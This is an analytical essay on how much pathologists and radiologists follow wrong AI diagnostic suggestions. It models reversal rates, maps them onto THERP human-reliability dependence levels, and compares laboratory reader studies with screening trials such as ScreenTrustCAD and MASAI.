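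Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. Unusually bad or good estimates tend to be followed by more typical ones. Sorting the images by the size of the AI's error would avoid selecting readings by the reader's luck. But researchers would still need people to read the images twice without the AI to find out how much of the remaining movement it caused. Until someone does that, 0.30 is not a reliable estimate of the weight that pathologists give to poor advice.

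### The weight that changes a decision

Let T be a cut-off that lies between the reader's first estimate I and the advice A. If she gives the advice a weight of w, her final estimate is

F = I + w(A − I).

If I is below T and A is above it, she crosses the cut-off when w(A − I) is greater than T − I, which means when

w > (T − I)/(A − I).

The condition is the same when I is above T and A is below T, because both differences change sign. The right side, which we can call the critical weight, is the share of the distance from her estimate to the advice that she can move without changing her decision.

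Suppose the cut-off is 25% and a reader's first estimate is 20%. Advice of 40% then has a critical weight of 5/20, or 0.25. If she gives the advice a weight of 0.44, she ends up at 28.8% and changes her decision. Advice of 30% has a critical weight of 0.5, so with the same weight of 0.44 she ends up at 24.4% and keeps her decision. The table gives critical weights for other combinations.

| First estimate | AI says 30% | AI says 40% | AI says 60% |
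|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 24% | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

A reader who always gives the AI's advice a weight of 0.44 changes her decision in six of the nine combinations. At 24%, she would have to ignore the AI almost completely to keep her original decision.

If her first estimate and the AI's figure are both on the wrong side of the cut-off, she stays on the wrong side whatever weight she gives the advice, whether she ignores it, adopts it or averages the two figures. Only a fresh look at the image, or a final estimate outside the range between the two figures, can correct her decision.

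Such shared errors can be common. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig et al., 2024), a companion paper on the same pathology experiment, cites a study by Rosenbacke in which physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, the physicians almost never revised it. These cases, which a count of reversals would leave out, made up two thirds of all errors in the study.

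An AI that agrees with a wrong estimate could still do harm by making the reader too sure of it. When the pathologists' own estimates were wrong, their confidence averaged 3.87 out of 5 if the AI made a similar error and 3.24 if its figure was far from theirs. A pathologist who feels sure is probably less likely to ask a colleague or count the cells. But the comparison doesn't show how confident the same people would have been about the same images without the AI.

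### Averaging compared with all-or-nothing adoption

When the AI is on the wrong side of a cut-off, the reversal rate r is the share of correct first answers for which the reader's weight of advice exceeds the critical weight. The rate therefore depends on how the individual weights are distributed, not just on their average.

Suppose that readers in one group always give the AI's figure a weight of 0.44, while those in a second group adopt it fully in 44% of readings and ignore it in the rest. Both groups have a mean weight of 0.44. If everyone starts at 20% and the AI's incorrect figure is 40%, everyone in the first group moves to 28.8% and changes to the wrong decision, while the second group does so in 44% of readings. If the AI's incorrect figure is 30%, the first group moves only to 24.4% and nobody in it changes their decision, but the second group's rate is still 44%.

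Real groups are likely to be mixtures. In the experiment by Pálfi and colleagues, for example, GPs kept their first estimate in 29% of responses, adopted the algorithm's in 27% and compromised in the rest. The last row below gives every compromise a weight of 0.6, roughly the average for those responses, and assumes that the GPs would respond to wrong advice in the same way.

| Readers | Reversals at a critical weight of 0.25 | At 0.50 | At 0.75 |
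|---|---|---|---|
| All use 0.44 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 44% adopt, 56% ignore | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Mixture like the GPs' | 71% | 71% | 27% |

The mean weight alone only narrows the reversal rate to a range. If the mean weight is m, the critical weight is c, and all individual weights are between 0 and 1, the reversal rate is at most m/c, or 100% if that is smaller. The rate comes close to this maximum when as many people as possible go just past c and the rest ignore the advice. If m is larger than c, the rate is at least (m − c)/(1 − c), which happens when some people adopt the advice fully and everyone else stops at c. If m is not larger than c, the rate can be zero. With a mean weight of 0.44, the reversal rate can be anywhere from 25% to 100% at a critical weight of 0.25, and from zero to 88% at a critical weight of 0.5.

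The two groups also make different kinds of error. When the AI's figure is 40%, the people who average end up at 28.8%, and those who adopt its figure end up at 40%. A laboratory that rechecked every sample between 20% and 30% would catch the first group's errors but not the second's.

We can't tell from the published regression weights which group the pathologists resembled, because both groups would produce about the same coefficients. A histogram of the individual weights would be more informative. If most were near 0 or 1, the pathologists were mainly choosing between their own figure and the AI's.

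### Small and large AI errors

So far, every reader has started from the same estimate, but in practice first estimates vary, and some are already wrong. Suppose a sample contains 15% tumor cells and unaided estimates follow a bell curve around that value with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 84% of readers would then correctly put the sample below 25%. The table shows how many of these correct answers a wrong AI figure would overturn in the two groups.

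| AI says | All use 0.44 | 44% adopt, 56% ignore |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 5% | 44% |
| 35% | 30% | 44% |
| 50% | 80% | 44% |

When readers average their own judgment with the AI's, the number of wrong decisions depends heavily on the size of the AI's error. An experimenter who planted only small errors could conclude that these readers are hard to mislead, even though they would give up most of their right answers if the AI made large errors. For readers who either adopt the advice or ignore it, the size of the error makes no difference as long as it is large enough to cross the cut-off and doesn't make them more suspicious.

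Giving less weight to distant advice would limit the damage from large errors. In the companion paper, Rosbach and colleagues argue that the pathologists did something like this and showed confirmation bias by preferring advice that matched their own mistakes. They first point out that the further the AI's figure was from a pathologist's first estimate, the further the final estimate stayed from the AI's figure, with a slope of 0.61. But a pathologist who always moved 39% of the way toward the advice, however distant it was, would produce the same slope.

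They recognised this problem and ran another analysis, limited to readings in which the first and final estimates were both off by more than 5 points. When the AI made a similar error and its figure lay within 15 points of the first estimate, the figure had a weight of 0.60. When its figure was more than 15 points away, the weight was 0.43. This is weak evidence that closeness mattered. The standard errors of the weights are 0.17 and 0.06, so the difference of 0.17 is no larger than its own standard error. The selection also favours finding an effect of closeness, because the researchers kept a reading in the first group only if the final estimate erred in the same direction as the AI, but did not apply this condition to the second group.

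Even if the two weights are right, reducing the weight to 0.43 would hardly help. In the example with a true value of 15%, an AI figure of 50% would still overturn 78% of right answers, down from 80%. A reader whose own estimate is 15% would stay below the cut-off only by giving the AI figure a weight below 0.29.

The companion paper also reports that time pressure weakened confirmation bias, based on a drop in the slope from 0.65 to 0.56. By the same arithmetic, participants moved 44% of the way toward the AI under time pressure, instead of 35%. This is essentially the increase in weight described earlier, not a separate effect on how people treat advice they agree with.

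### Thirty-eight overturned decisions

Rosbach and colleagues also compared every estimate with the 25% cut-off. In 38 of the 560 readings with AI, participants switched from the correct side of the cut-off, where their unaided estimate had been, to the wrong side, which was the side the AI's estimate was on. Another 29 readings moved from the wrong side to the correct one, again matching the AI.

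They conclude that the pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessments, since these 67 changes are only 12% of the readings. But a participant could make such a change only if her first estimate and the AI's figure were on opposite sides of 25%. That would rarely happen for a sample with 80% tumor cells. Someone who raised her estimate from 50% to 70% because the AI's figure was 90% would have moved halfway toward it but would not be counted among the 67.

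38 out of 560, or 7%, is too low for a reversal rate, because the AI figure may have been on the right side of the cut-off in most of the readings. The trade magazine The Pathologist quotes a report's claim that the 7% "represents real patients receiving wrong answers". But the experiment involved no treatment decisions and used images from public research collections.

A better denominator is the number of readings in which the AI was on the wrong side of 25%. The paper does not say how many images this involved, so the table uses assumed numbers. There must have been at least two, because each of the 28 participants read each image only once with AI. Ten is a reasonable upper limit, because Rosbach and colleagues describe the AI's output as highly accurate on about half of the 20 images. Calculating a reversal rate also requires N, the unaided error rate on those images, for which the last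 two columns use assumed values of 20% and 40%.

| Images with AI on the wrong side (assumed) | Readings | Overturned, share of these readings | r if N is 20% | r if N is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 68% | 85% | impossible |
| 3 | 84 | 45% | 57% | 75% |
| 4 | 112 | 34% | 42% | 57% |
| 6 | 168 | 23% | 28% | 38% |
| 10 | 280 | 14% | 17% | 23% |

With two images and an N of 40%, there would be fewer than 38 right answers to overturn. Rosbach and colleagues published the participants' answers with the paper, and that data could replace all of these assumptions.

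The conditional error probability W would be higher than the share of overturned decisions, because it also includes people who were wrong both times. If the AI was on the wrong side for four images and its advice didn't happen to correct anyone on them, W would be 54% with an N of 20% and 74% with an N of 40%. An N of 40% may be more realistic if the AI's mistakes were mostly on samples with a true value close to 25%, where people also easily end up on the wrong side.

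The AI didn't necessarily cause all 38 changes. Some could come from inconsistency in the pathologists' own estimates. Suppose a pathologist's unaided estimates for a sample with 20% tumor cells scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that two estimates made weeks apart are independent. If her first estimate is on the right side of the cut-off, her second still has a 31% chance of being on the wrong side without any AI. That chance is lower for samples further from the cut-off.

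Of the 67 changes toward the AI, 38 were wrong and 29 were right, even though the participants' average error fell by more than 2 points. Both results are possible because the average includes all images, while the decisions depend mainly on estimates near the 25% cut-off. An AI could bring estimates of 60% closer to a true value of 80% and still wrongly push estimates of 20% over the cut-off. With only 67 changes, the split could easily be due to chance. It also leaves out any changes away from the AI, so it does not show whether participants made more wrong decisions overall.

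The number of overturned decisions was 19 both with and without the countdown. In these readings, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues attribute the larger errors to heavier reliance on the AI under time pressure. But the difference of 8.4 points is less than one and a half times its standard error, even if all the readings are treated as independent. The AI's extra weight of 0.07 is also much too small to explain the difference. That increase moves an estimate by only 2.8 points when the AI's figure is 40 points away. Moving it by 8.4 points would require a gap of 120 points, and the scale ends at 100.

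## Reader-study results in a human reliability model

Suppose an operator at a nuclear plant sets a valve and a colleague checks it. If each fails once in 100 times and their failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 times. The true rate is probably much higher, because the colleague may expect the valve to be right when someone has just set it, or the same misleading label may confuse them both. A radiologist who checks an AI's work is in a similar position to the colleague, so the method engineers use to estimate double failures is useful for her too.

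Human reliability analysis estimates the probability of such failures. Analysts break a job into tasks, give each task an error probability and combine these into an overall chance of failure. One of the most widely used methods is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann set out in 1983 in the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. In THERP, the failure of one task raises the failure probability of the next.

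### Five levels of dependence

The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence based on how closely the check and the original task are related in function, place and time. Each level has its own equation for the chance that the check fails after the original task has failed. In the table, N is the chance that the check would fail anyway. For a reader, this is the unaided error rate on the cases that the AI gets wrong.

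| Dependence | Chance that the check fails | r | If N is 1% | If N is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0 | 1% | 10% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.05 | 6% | 14.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.14 | 15% | 23% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.50 | 50.5% | 55% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The equations look different, but all five have the form

N + (1 − N)r.

For low dependence, for example, (1 + 19N)/20 equals N + (1 − N)/20, which is the formula for the conditional error probability W when r is 1/20 and wrong suggestions never correct an error. THERP's levels are therefore reversal rates. At high dependence, half of the checks that would have succeeded fail because the original task failed. The operator and his colleague would then both fail about once in 200 times rather than once in 10,000.

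The values 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 rest on expert judgment. Yang and Park (2026) write in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that these values have no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park replace the five equations with one, in which r can take any value from 0 to 1, and estimate r from counts. Of the trials in which one action failed, they take the share in which the next action also failed, subtract N and divide by 1 − N. The result is the same as the lower bound on r from a reader study, (W − N)/(1 − N).

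Yang and Park's data came from student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For eight example pairs of actions, the estimates of r ranged from 0.20 to 1. These estimates are very uncertain because only one or two students failed both actions in any pair. One of the estimates of 1 comes from a single student, the only one of 16 to fail a step, who then failed the next step too. Yang and Park also had no measured value of N, so they used a general figure of 0.1% from another method. If the students would have failed an action 20% of the time anyway, an observed failure rate of 33% would give an r of 0.17 instead of 0.33. Reader studies are also small, but most of them measured N.

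The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has developed a newer method that doesn't use the five levels. It belongs to the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS) family of methods. The analyst works out how the earlier failure changes the conditions for the later task, such as the time available, and then recalculates the later task's error probability. In its slides, the NRC distinguishes consequential, resource-sharing and cognitive dependency. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) invited comments on the report that describes the method.

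When the AI leaves a cancer unmarked, an analyst using this approach would need to know how much reduced search and lower suspicion each raise the error rate. The reader studies rarely show this. Both methods were also designed for one human failure followed by another, so applying them to an AI's error extends them beyond the use they were designed for.

*Dependency Idioms for Quantitative Human Reliability Analysis* (Paglioni and Groth, 2024) criticises current methods for not explaining what causes dependency. The reversal rate has the same weakness, because it shows how many right answers readers gave up but not why.

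### The studies on one scale

The next table puts the experiments on this scale. Where it gives three figures, they are for inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers, in that order.

| Study | Wrong suggestion | r | What the figure assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues | Cancer left unmarked | 0.45 | Medians behave like averages, and the missing marks caused the whole drop (0.24 if readers also became less willing to recall anyone) |
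| Alberdi | Cancer left unmarked | 0.54 | The groups with and without the software were equally skilled |
| Bernstein and colleagues, misses | "Normal" for a patient with cancer | 0.18–0.31 | Rereading the same images had no effect of its own |
| Bernstein and colleagues, false alarms | "Abnormal" for a patient without cancer | 0.60–0.71 | The same, and the very uncertain N of 51% is right |
| Kim and colleagues | Harmless structure marked as an aneurysm | 0.63, 0.22, 0 | Any rating above "certainly absent" is an error |
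| Pesapane and colleagues, AI-second | BI-RADS category one step off | 0.34 | All 180 first answers were right (0.39 if 86% were) |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong BI-RADS category | 0.75, 0.69, 0.45 | Readers would have done as well alone as with correct suggestions |
| Tschandl and colleagues | Random wrong diagnosis of a skin lesion | 0.10 | Readers were as accurate unaided as those in an earlier part of the study |
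| Küper | Wrong rating of a skin lesion | 0.14 | No answer would have changed on a second look |
| Chanda and colleagues | Language model's own wrong answer | 0.35 | No answer would have changed on a second look |

Many of these figures lie between 0.14 and 0.50, where THERP has no level. With an N of 10%, a reversal rate of 0.31 gives a W of 38%. Rounding the rate down to moderate dependence would give 23%, and rounding it up to high dependence would give 55%. Using the measured rate is better than rounding to the nearest level.

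An analyst who followed THERP's criteria would probably choose high or even complete dependence for an AI mark on a mammogram, because the mark and the radiologist's judgment concern the same lesion, on the same image, at nearly the same time. Most of the measured rates are lower than those levels imply, so the radiologists evidently judged more independently than the closeness of the two tasks would suggest.

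The figures for Dratsch and colleagues are too high because of the assumption behind them. If all three groups would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, their reversal rates would be 0.67, 0.59 and 0.24. The estimate for the very experienced group is especially sensitive to this assumption.

The rate also depends on which outcome is used. In Kim and colleagues' study, the moderately experienced group's ratings give a rate of 0.22, but its advice on follow-up examinations gives only 0.05. Some of these readers became less certain that the artery was normal without changing their advice. For the inexperienced group, the two outcomes give nearly the same rate, 0.63 and 0.60.

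The lowest figure above zero comes from dermatology. Tschandl and colleagues gave 155 readers false probabilities that favoured a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis, and their accuracy fell by a median of 6.3 percentage points. Dividing this drop by 63.6%, the unaided accuracy in an earlier part of the study, gives 0.10. This estimate is rough because it combines two groups of readers and treats a median as a mean.

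That rate is surprisingly low, because experts in the earlier part often changed their diagnosis when the AI disagreed with them. They did so in 30% of cases when they were confident and in 54% when they weren't, although both figures have wide confidence intervals. The AI was usually right in that part, which may explain some of the difference. A random wrong diagnosis, such as a vascular lesion for an obvious mole, may also be easier to reject than an AI's natural errors.

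### An interval for ten readers and 14 cancers

None of these rates is precise. The 0.45 in the study by Taib and colleagues is based on 140 readings of unmarked cancers, but these came from only ten people reading the same 14 cancers.

A rough interval should allow for both sources of chance. Let n be the number of readers and m the number of cancers. Let u be the share of the variation in reversals that comes from differences between readers, and v the share that comes from differences between cancers. The variance of the estimated rate is then approximately

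r(1 − r)[u/n + v/m + (1 − u − v)/(nm)].

The median reader found ten of the 14 cancers unaided and could give up only those ten, so we set m to 10. The study does not report u or v. If we assume u is 0.1 and v is 0.3, the bracket equals 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.006, or 0.046. Multiplying by 0.45 × 0.55 gives a variance of about 0.0114, and the standard error is its square root, 0.107.

With so few readers and cancers, a 95% interval should extend about 2.26 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96, so it runs from 0.21 to 0.69. Treating all 100 readings as independent would give a misleadingly narrow interval, from 0.35 to 0.55. The wider interval still excludes THERP's moderate level, 0.14, but includes its high level. It accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that readers had become less willing to recall anyone.

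On these assumptions, doubling the number of readers would narrow the interval by about 9%, and doubling the number of cancers would narrow it by 22%. Collecting more cases that an AI got wrong may therefore improve the precision of r more than recruiting more radiologists, which is often difficult.

Published intervals can also be too narrow. Bernstein and colleagues report that radiologists missed 33.0% of the cancers that the AI labeled "Normal" when they thought its result would be saved, with an interval from 21.5% to 46.9%. That rate comes from five radiologists and four images, or 20 readings. Even 20 fully independent readings would give a wider interval, from about 17% to 55%.

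### How often both the AI and the reviewer fail

Suppose an AI errs in 5% of cases and a reviewer working alone would err on 10% of those same cases. If the AI's output had no influence on her, both would fail in 0.5% of all cases. With a reversal rate of 0.45,

W = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.45 = 0.505,

and both fail in 5% × 0.505, or about 2.5% of cases. The hospital should expect 25 undetected AI errors per 1,000 cases, five times as many as independence would imply. She still catches about half of the AI's errors. Using the ends of the interval for r, 0.21 and 0.69, gives between 14 and 36 undetected errors per 1,000.

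Improving the reviewer's unaided accuracy would make little difference. If training cut N from 10% to 5%, the expected number of undetected errors would fall only from 25 to 24 per 1,000. Even a reviewer who made no errors when working alone would let through between 22 and 23. With N at 10%, the hospital would need to reduce r to 0.11 to bring the number down to 10.

A more accurate AI would help, provided that reviewers didn't trust it correspondingly more. Halving its error rate to 2.5% would halve the number of undetected errors if r stayed the same. But if reviewers responded by accepting every suggestion, errors would still go undetected in 2.5% of cases.

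The 10% in this example is the reviewer's error rate on the cases that the AI gets wrong. A hospital is unlikely to know this rate, and using her average error rate instead can make the predicted W too low. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, before physicians saw the model's advice, they were wrong on 29% of all questions but on 48% of those that the model got wrong. Combining the 29% average with their reversal rate of 0.35 would predict a W of 54%, but the actual W was 66%.

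THERP can account for this difference because its dependence levels cover every reason for two failures to occur together. An analyst who started with the physicians' average error rate of 0.29 would calculate a dependence of (0.66 − 0.29)/(1 − 0.29), or about 0.52, close to THERP's high level. That value combines the influence of the advice with the effect of cases that were hard for both the model and the physicians.

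The two parts combine by multiplication. Let e be the reviewer's average error rate and h the rise in dependence due to shared difficulty, (N − e)/(1 − e). The total dependence d then satisfies

1 − d = (1 − h)(1 − r).

For these physicians, h is 0.26 and r is 0.35, so the total dependence d is 1 − (0.74 × 0.65), or 0.52. Hiding the model's answer would remove r but leave a dependence of 0.26, which is well above THERP's moderate level. A hospital can use either d with the average error rate or r with the error rate on cases the AI gets wrong. Using r with the average error rate would omit the shared difficulty, h.

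### When showing the suggestion still reduces errors

If a is the AI's error rate and C is the reviewer's error rate after correct suggestions, her total error rate with the AI is

aW + (1 − a)C.

Without the AI it is aN + (1 − a)D, where D is her unaided error rate on the cases that the AI gets right. Showing the suggestions therefore lowers the total if

a(W − N) < (1 − a)(D − C).

The left side is the share of all cases in which wrong suggestions add an error, and the right side is the share in which correct suggestions remove one. Solving for a gives the condition

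a < (D − C)/[(D − C) + (W − N)].

The right side of this condition is the break-even error rate for the AI.

In this example, the AI and reviewer are the same as before, with an a of 5%, an N of 10% and a W of 50.5%. Working alone, she also errs on 10% of the cases the AI gets right, but correct suggestions reduce this to 5%. Showing her the suggestions therefore lowers her total error rate from 10% to 7.3%. The break-even error rate for the AI is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.405), or 11%, which is more than twice its actual rate.

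However, the AI is also wrong in about a third of the cases she gets wrong when using it, compared with one twentieth of those she got wrong when working alone.

Suppose a more skilled colleague uses the same AI and has the same N and r. On cases the AI gets right, she errs 4% of the time unaided and 3% of the time with its suggestions. Using the AI raises her total error rate from 4.3% to 5.4%, because correct suggestions help her so little. Her break-even AI error rate is 2.4%, about half the actual rate. At the actual rate, the suggestions would help her only if her reversal rate were below 0.21.

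In a dermatology study by Tschandl and colleagues, experts who were unsure of their diagnosis gained 13.4 percentage points in accuracy from the AI, while confident experts changed by −0.7 points, with an interval from −6.8 to 5.4. If the true gain for confident experts is zero, any wrong suggestion that changes a right answer increases their total error rate.

The two dermatology experiments that counted answers before and after advice allow the same calculation with measured rates.

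| | Errors removed by correct advice (D − C) | Errors added by wrong advice (W − N) | Break-even AI error rate | Actual AI error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Küper | 3.1 points | 7.1 points | 31% | 21% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 16.1 points | 18.5 points | 47% | 12.5% |

Both groups made fewer errors overall with the AI, but the margin was much smaller for Küper's dermatologists, who followed it less often. A low reversal rate therefore does not guarantee that showing the suggestions will help.

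The study by Tschandl and colleagues gives an even higher threshold. Accuracy rose by a median of 9.5 points with the AI's regular output and fell by 6.3 with the falsified output, so the average reader would have broken even with about 60% of the output falsified. Readers are unlikely to keep trusting such a system for long. The break-even calculation assumes that they respond to each correct or wrong suggestion in the same way whatever the AI's error rate, which is reasonable for small changes in that rate but not for large ones.

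A lower total also doesn't mean that a human reviewer is worth having. In the first example, the reader makes errors in 7.3% of cases with the AI's help, while the AI alone makes errors in 5%. She catches about half of the AI's errors but makes new ones on cases that it got right. The hospital may still want her to review the AI's output if catching its errors matters more than avoiding new ones, perhaps because the AI's errors are more dangerous.

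### Different rates for missed disease and false alarms

These examples use one reversal rate for all errors, but readers can respond very differently to missed disease and false alarms. In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, r was much higher for false alarms than for misses. In the study by Taib and colleagues, by contrast, readers recalled fewer of the healthy women whom the AI had falsely marked.

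For those false marks, N was 79% and W was 61%, so the formula gives (0.61 − 0.79)/0.21, or −0.86. A reversal rate can't be negative, but the formula gives a negative value here because the unaided errors that readers corrected on these women outnumbered the right answers they gave up. Yang and Park's procedure would replace the negative value with zero, which they interpret as no positive dependence. This keeps the model's probabilities valid but hides that readers did better with the AI's wrong marks than without any AI output.

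A screening service would therefore need to do two calculations. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 women have cancer, and that the AI leaves one of the cancers unmarked and puts false marks on the images of 100 healthy women. If readers have the N of 29% and r of 0.45 measured by Taib and colleagues, the chance that they miss the unmarked cancer rises from 29% to 61%, which adds about 0.3 missed cancers per 1,000 women.

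Suppose that readers would have recalled 5 of the 100 women with false marks without the AI. The same r of 0.45 would raise that number to 48, and the 0.60 from Bernstein and colleagues would raise it to 62. But the mammography readers' own response to false marks suggests that it might not rise at all. A service that took its r from unmarked cancers could therefore predict 43 needless recalls that never happen.

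Adding the two kinds of error together can also be misleading. With an r of 0.45 for both, the wrong suggestions add 0.3 missed cancers and 43 needless recalls, so the total is almost entirely recalls. If the service considers one missed cancer as bad as 100 needless recalls, the extra missed cancers count as 32 needless recalls, and the two harms are of similar size. The service can include this in the break-even condition by weighting each kind of error by how harmful it is before comparing the effects of the AI's correct and wrong suggestions.

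## Whether laboratory rates hold in routine reading

A hospital that bases its calculations on a reversal rate of 0.45 assumes that radiologists follow wrong suggestions as often at work as they did in an experiment. But in the experiments, the AI erred more often and disease was far more common than in routine reading. Some of the AI systems were fake, no patient depended on the answers, and readers had little time to learn the tool. Some of these differences probably make the laboratory rates too low and others too high. The same difference can also affect the rate in one direction when the AI misses a cancer and in the other when it raises a false alarm.

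### How often the AI is wrong

Several of the experiments used wrong suggestions in 20% to 40% of cases. For comparison, *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) describes a test of commercial software on 26,693 screening mammograms. At the stricter of two thresholds, the software flagged 14% of them. It found only 74.4% of the cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging*, but cancer is so rare that 99.8% of the unflagged examinations were free of it. The software also raised 3,625 false alarms, about 97% of everything it flagged.

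A radiologist who used this software every day would therefore find that nearly all unflagged examinations were normal, and so were nearly all flagged ones. She would have good reason to trust the software when it flagged nothing and to doubt it when it flagged something. The reversal rate r should then be higher than in the laboratory for unflagged cancers and lower for false alarms.

Research on other kinds of automation supports the first half of this prediction. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on a questionnaire about reliance on automation, cites an experiment in which people caught more of an aid's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than people working without an aid. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 participants monitored several automated displays that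 were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. They also caught fewer failures when they had more work, which matters for radiologists with many mammograms to read.

### Rare cancers

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, compared how radiologists read the same mammograms in a clinic and in a laboratory. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of women with cancer from about 0.3% to only 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic. When six of them later read the whole set in a laboratory, where half of the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

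The radiologists could see the marks of older detection software, so these are not quite unaided error rates. But they suggest that N, the unaided error rate on the cases the AI gets wrong, is higher in the clinic than in the laboratory. If r is 0.45, an increase in N from 12% to 30% would raise W, the probability that a reader errs when the AI is wrong, from 52% to about 62%.

Rarity may increase r as well. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) cites an experiment by Drew in which people used an aid to search for a letter T among Ls. The aid's errors did more harm when the T was rare. One explanation is that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report a target. In Kunar's own experiments, students looked for cancers in 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained one. They missed the most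 cancers when the software marked nothing. Even that 10% is far above the share of screened women who have cancer.

The study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues gives a reason to expect the opposite. Without AI, its readers recalled 81% of the women with cancer, compared with 61% in the original screening. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed.

Some of those 39 may have been cancers that the readers would never have reported in ordinary screening. With AI, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' readers withdrew 161 of the 416 positive reads they had rated 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion, but only 7 of the 156 they had rated 4 or 5. Readers in a clinic probably report fewer borderline findings. Their remaining right answers would be harder to overturn, which would lower r even as N rises. The study's data could test this because they include each woman's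 original screening decision. If the original radiologists had cleared most of the women with those 39 cancers, the laboratory rate would be a poor estimate of the rate in the clinic.

### Sham systems, real patients and unfamiliar tools

A sham system's effect on r depends on how plausible its errors are, but its effect on N is easier to predict. Hall reports that the cancers the AI missed in the American test were often smaller, and small cancers are harder for people to detect too. An experimenter who has the sham system mark an obvious cancer "normal" will therefore underestimate N.

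A radiologist whose patient could die of a missed cancer may look harder than one in an experiment, which would lower r for unmarked cancers. Legal risk could raise r for false alarms. High stakes did not make up for the rarity of cancer in the experiment by Evans and colleagues. Radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic, although the researchers argue that motivation was, if anything, higher there. In the clinic, a radiologist can usually compare the image with earlier mammograms, which the readers in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues did not have. A mass that was not there two years ago gives her a reason to keep her answer when the AI has marked nothing.

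Readers will probably rely more on a tool as they gain experience with it, if it usually proves right. A radiologist learns about needless recalls within weeks, but she rarely learns of a cancer that both she and the AI missed, and if she does, it may be a year or more later. Her trust in images the AI leaves unmarked can therefore grow almost unchecked while her trust in its marks declines. The reader studies lasted a few sessions at most, so they can't show how large this effect is after years of use.

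### When radiologists reject the AI's alarms

Radiologists can also trust AI too little. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI system independently read the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged an examination, radiologists discussed it in a consensus meeting and decided whether to recall the woman. The table gives the results from *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues.

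| Flagged by | Examinations | Women recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

At the consensus meetings, readers recalled women three times as often after a flag from one radiologist as after a flag from the AI alone, but they found cancer in a much smaller share of the women recalled after a radiologist's flag. This suggests that they gave too much weight to a colleague's suspicion and too little to the AI's.

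However, the gap between 22% and 3.4% exaggerates the difference in the quality of the flags. After the meetings, cancer was found in 1.0% of all the examinations that only the AI flagged, compared with 0.5% of those that only one radiologist flagged. If the radiologists recalled only the most striking of the AI's cases, we should expect a high share of cancers among them. To show that the radiologists were too strict, we would need to know how many of the other 1,800 women had cancer. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers plan to follow up these women, and that they acknowledge the recall rate may also have been low because the signs flagged by the AI are less obvious to radiologists.

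These results concern the AI's alarms and provide little evidence about cancers the AI did not mark. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the two radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's results. The absence of a mark therefore could not make them search less or dismiss a lesion they had noticed. If both radiologists and the AI missed a cancer, the examination never reached a consensus meeting.

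The absence of an AI flag could still have had some influence on decisions at the meetings, which considered 2,487 examinations that only radiologists had flagged. Even without an AI flag, 623 of these women were recalled, and 18 cancers were found. But a radiologist considering a colleague's suspicion is in a very different position from one looking at an unmarked image alone.

### What a net gain in detection can hide

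Fenton and colleagues (2007) and Lehman and colleagues (2015), both cited by Kunar, found little benefit from CAD in large studies of routine screening. Kunar puts the cost of CAD at an estimated $400 million or more a year. She notes that researchers typically test such systems on sets of mammograms with many cancers, and that people search such sets differently. The population studies measured how well radiologists and software did together, so a disappointing result could mean that radiologists ignored correct marks, that they missed more unmarked cancers, or that the software was poor.

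Recent results with AI are better. The MASAI trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found after a normal screening result and before the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with ordinary double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore shows that AI support was not much worse by this measure, but not that it was better.

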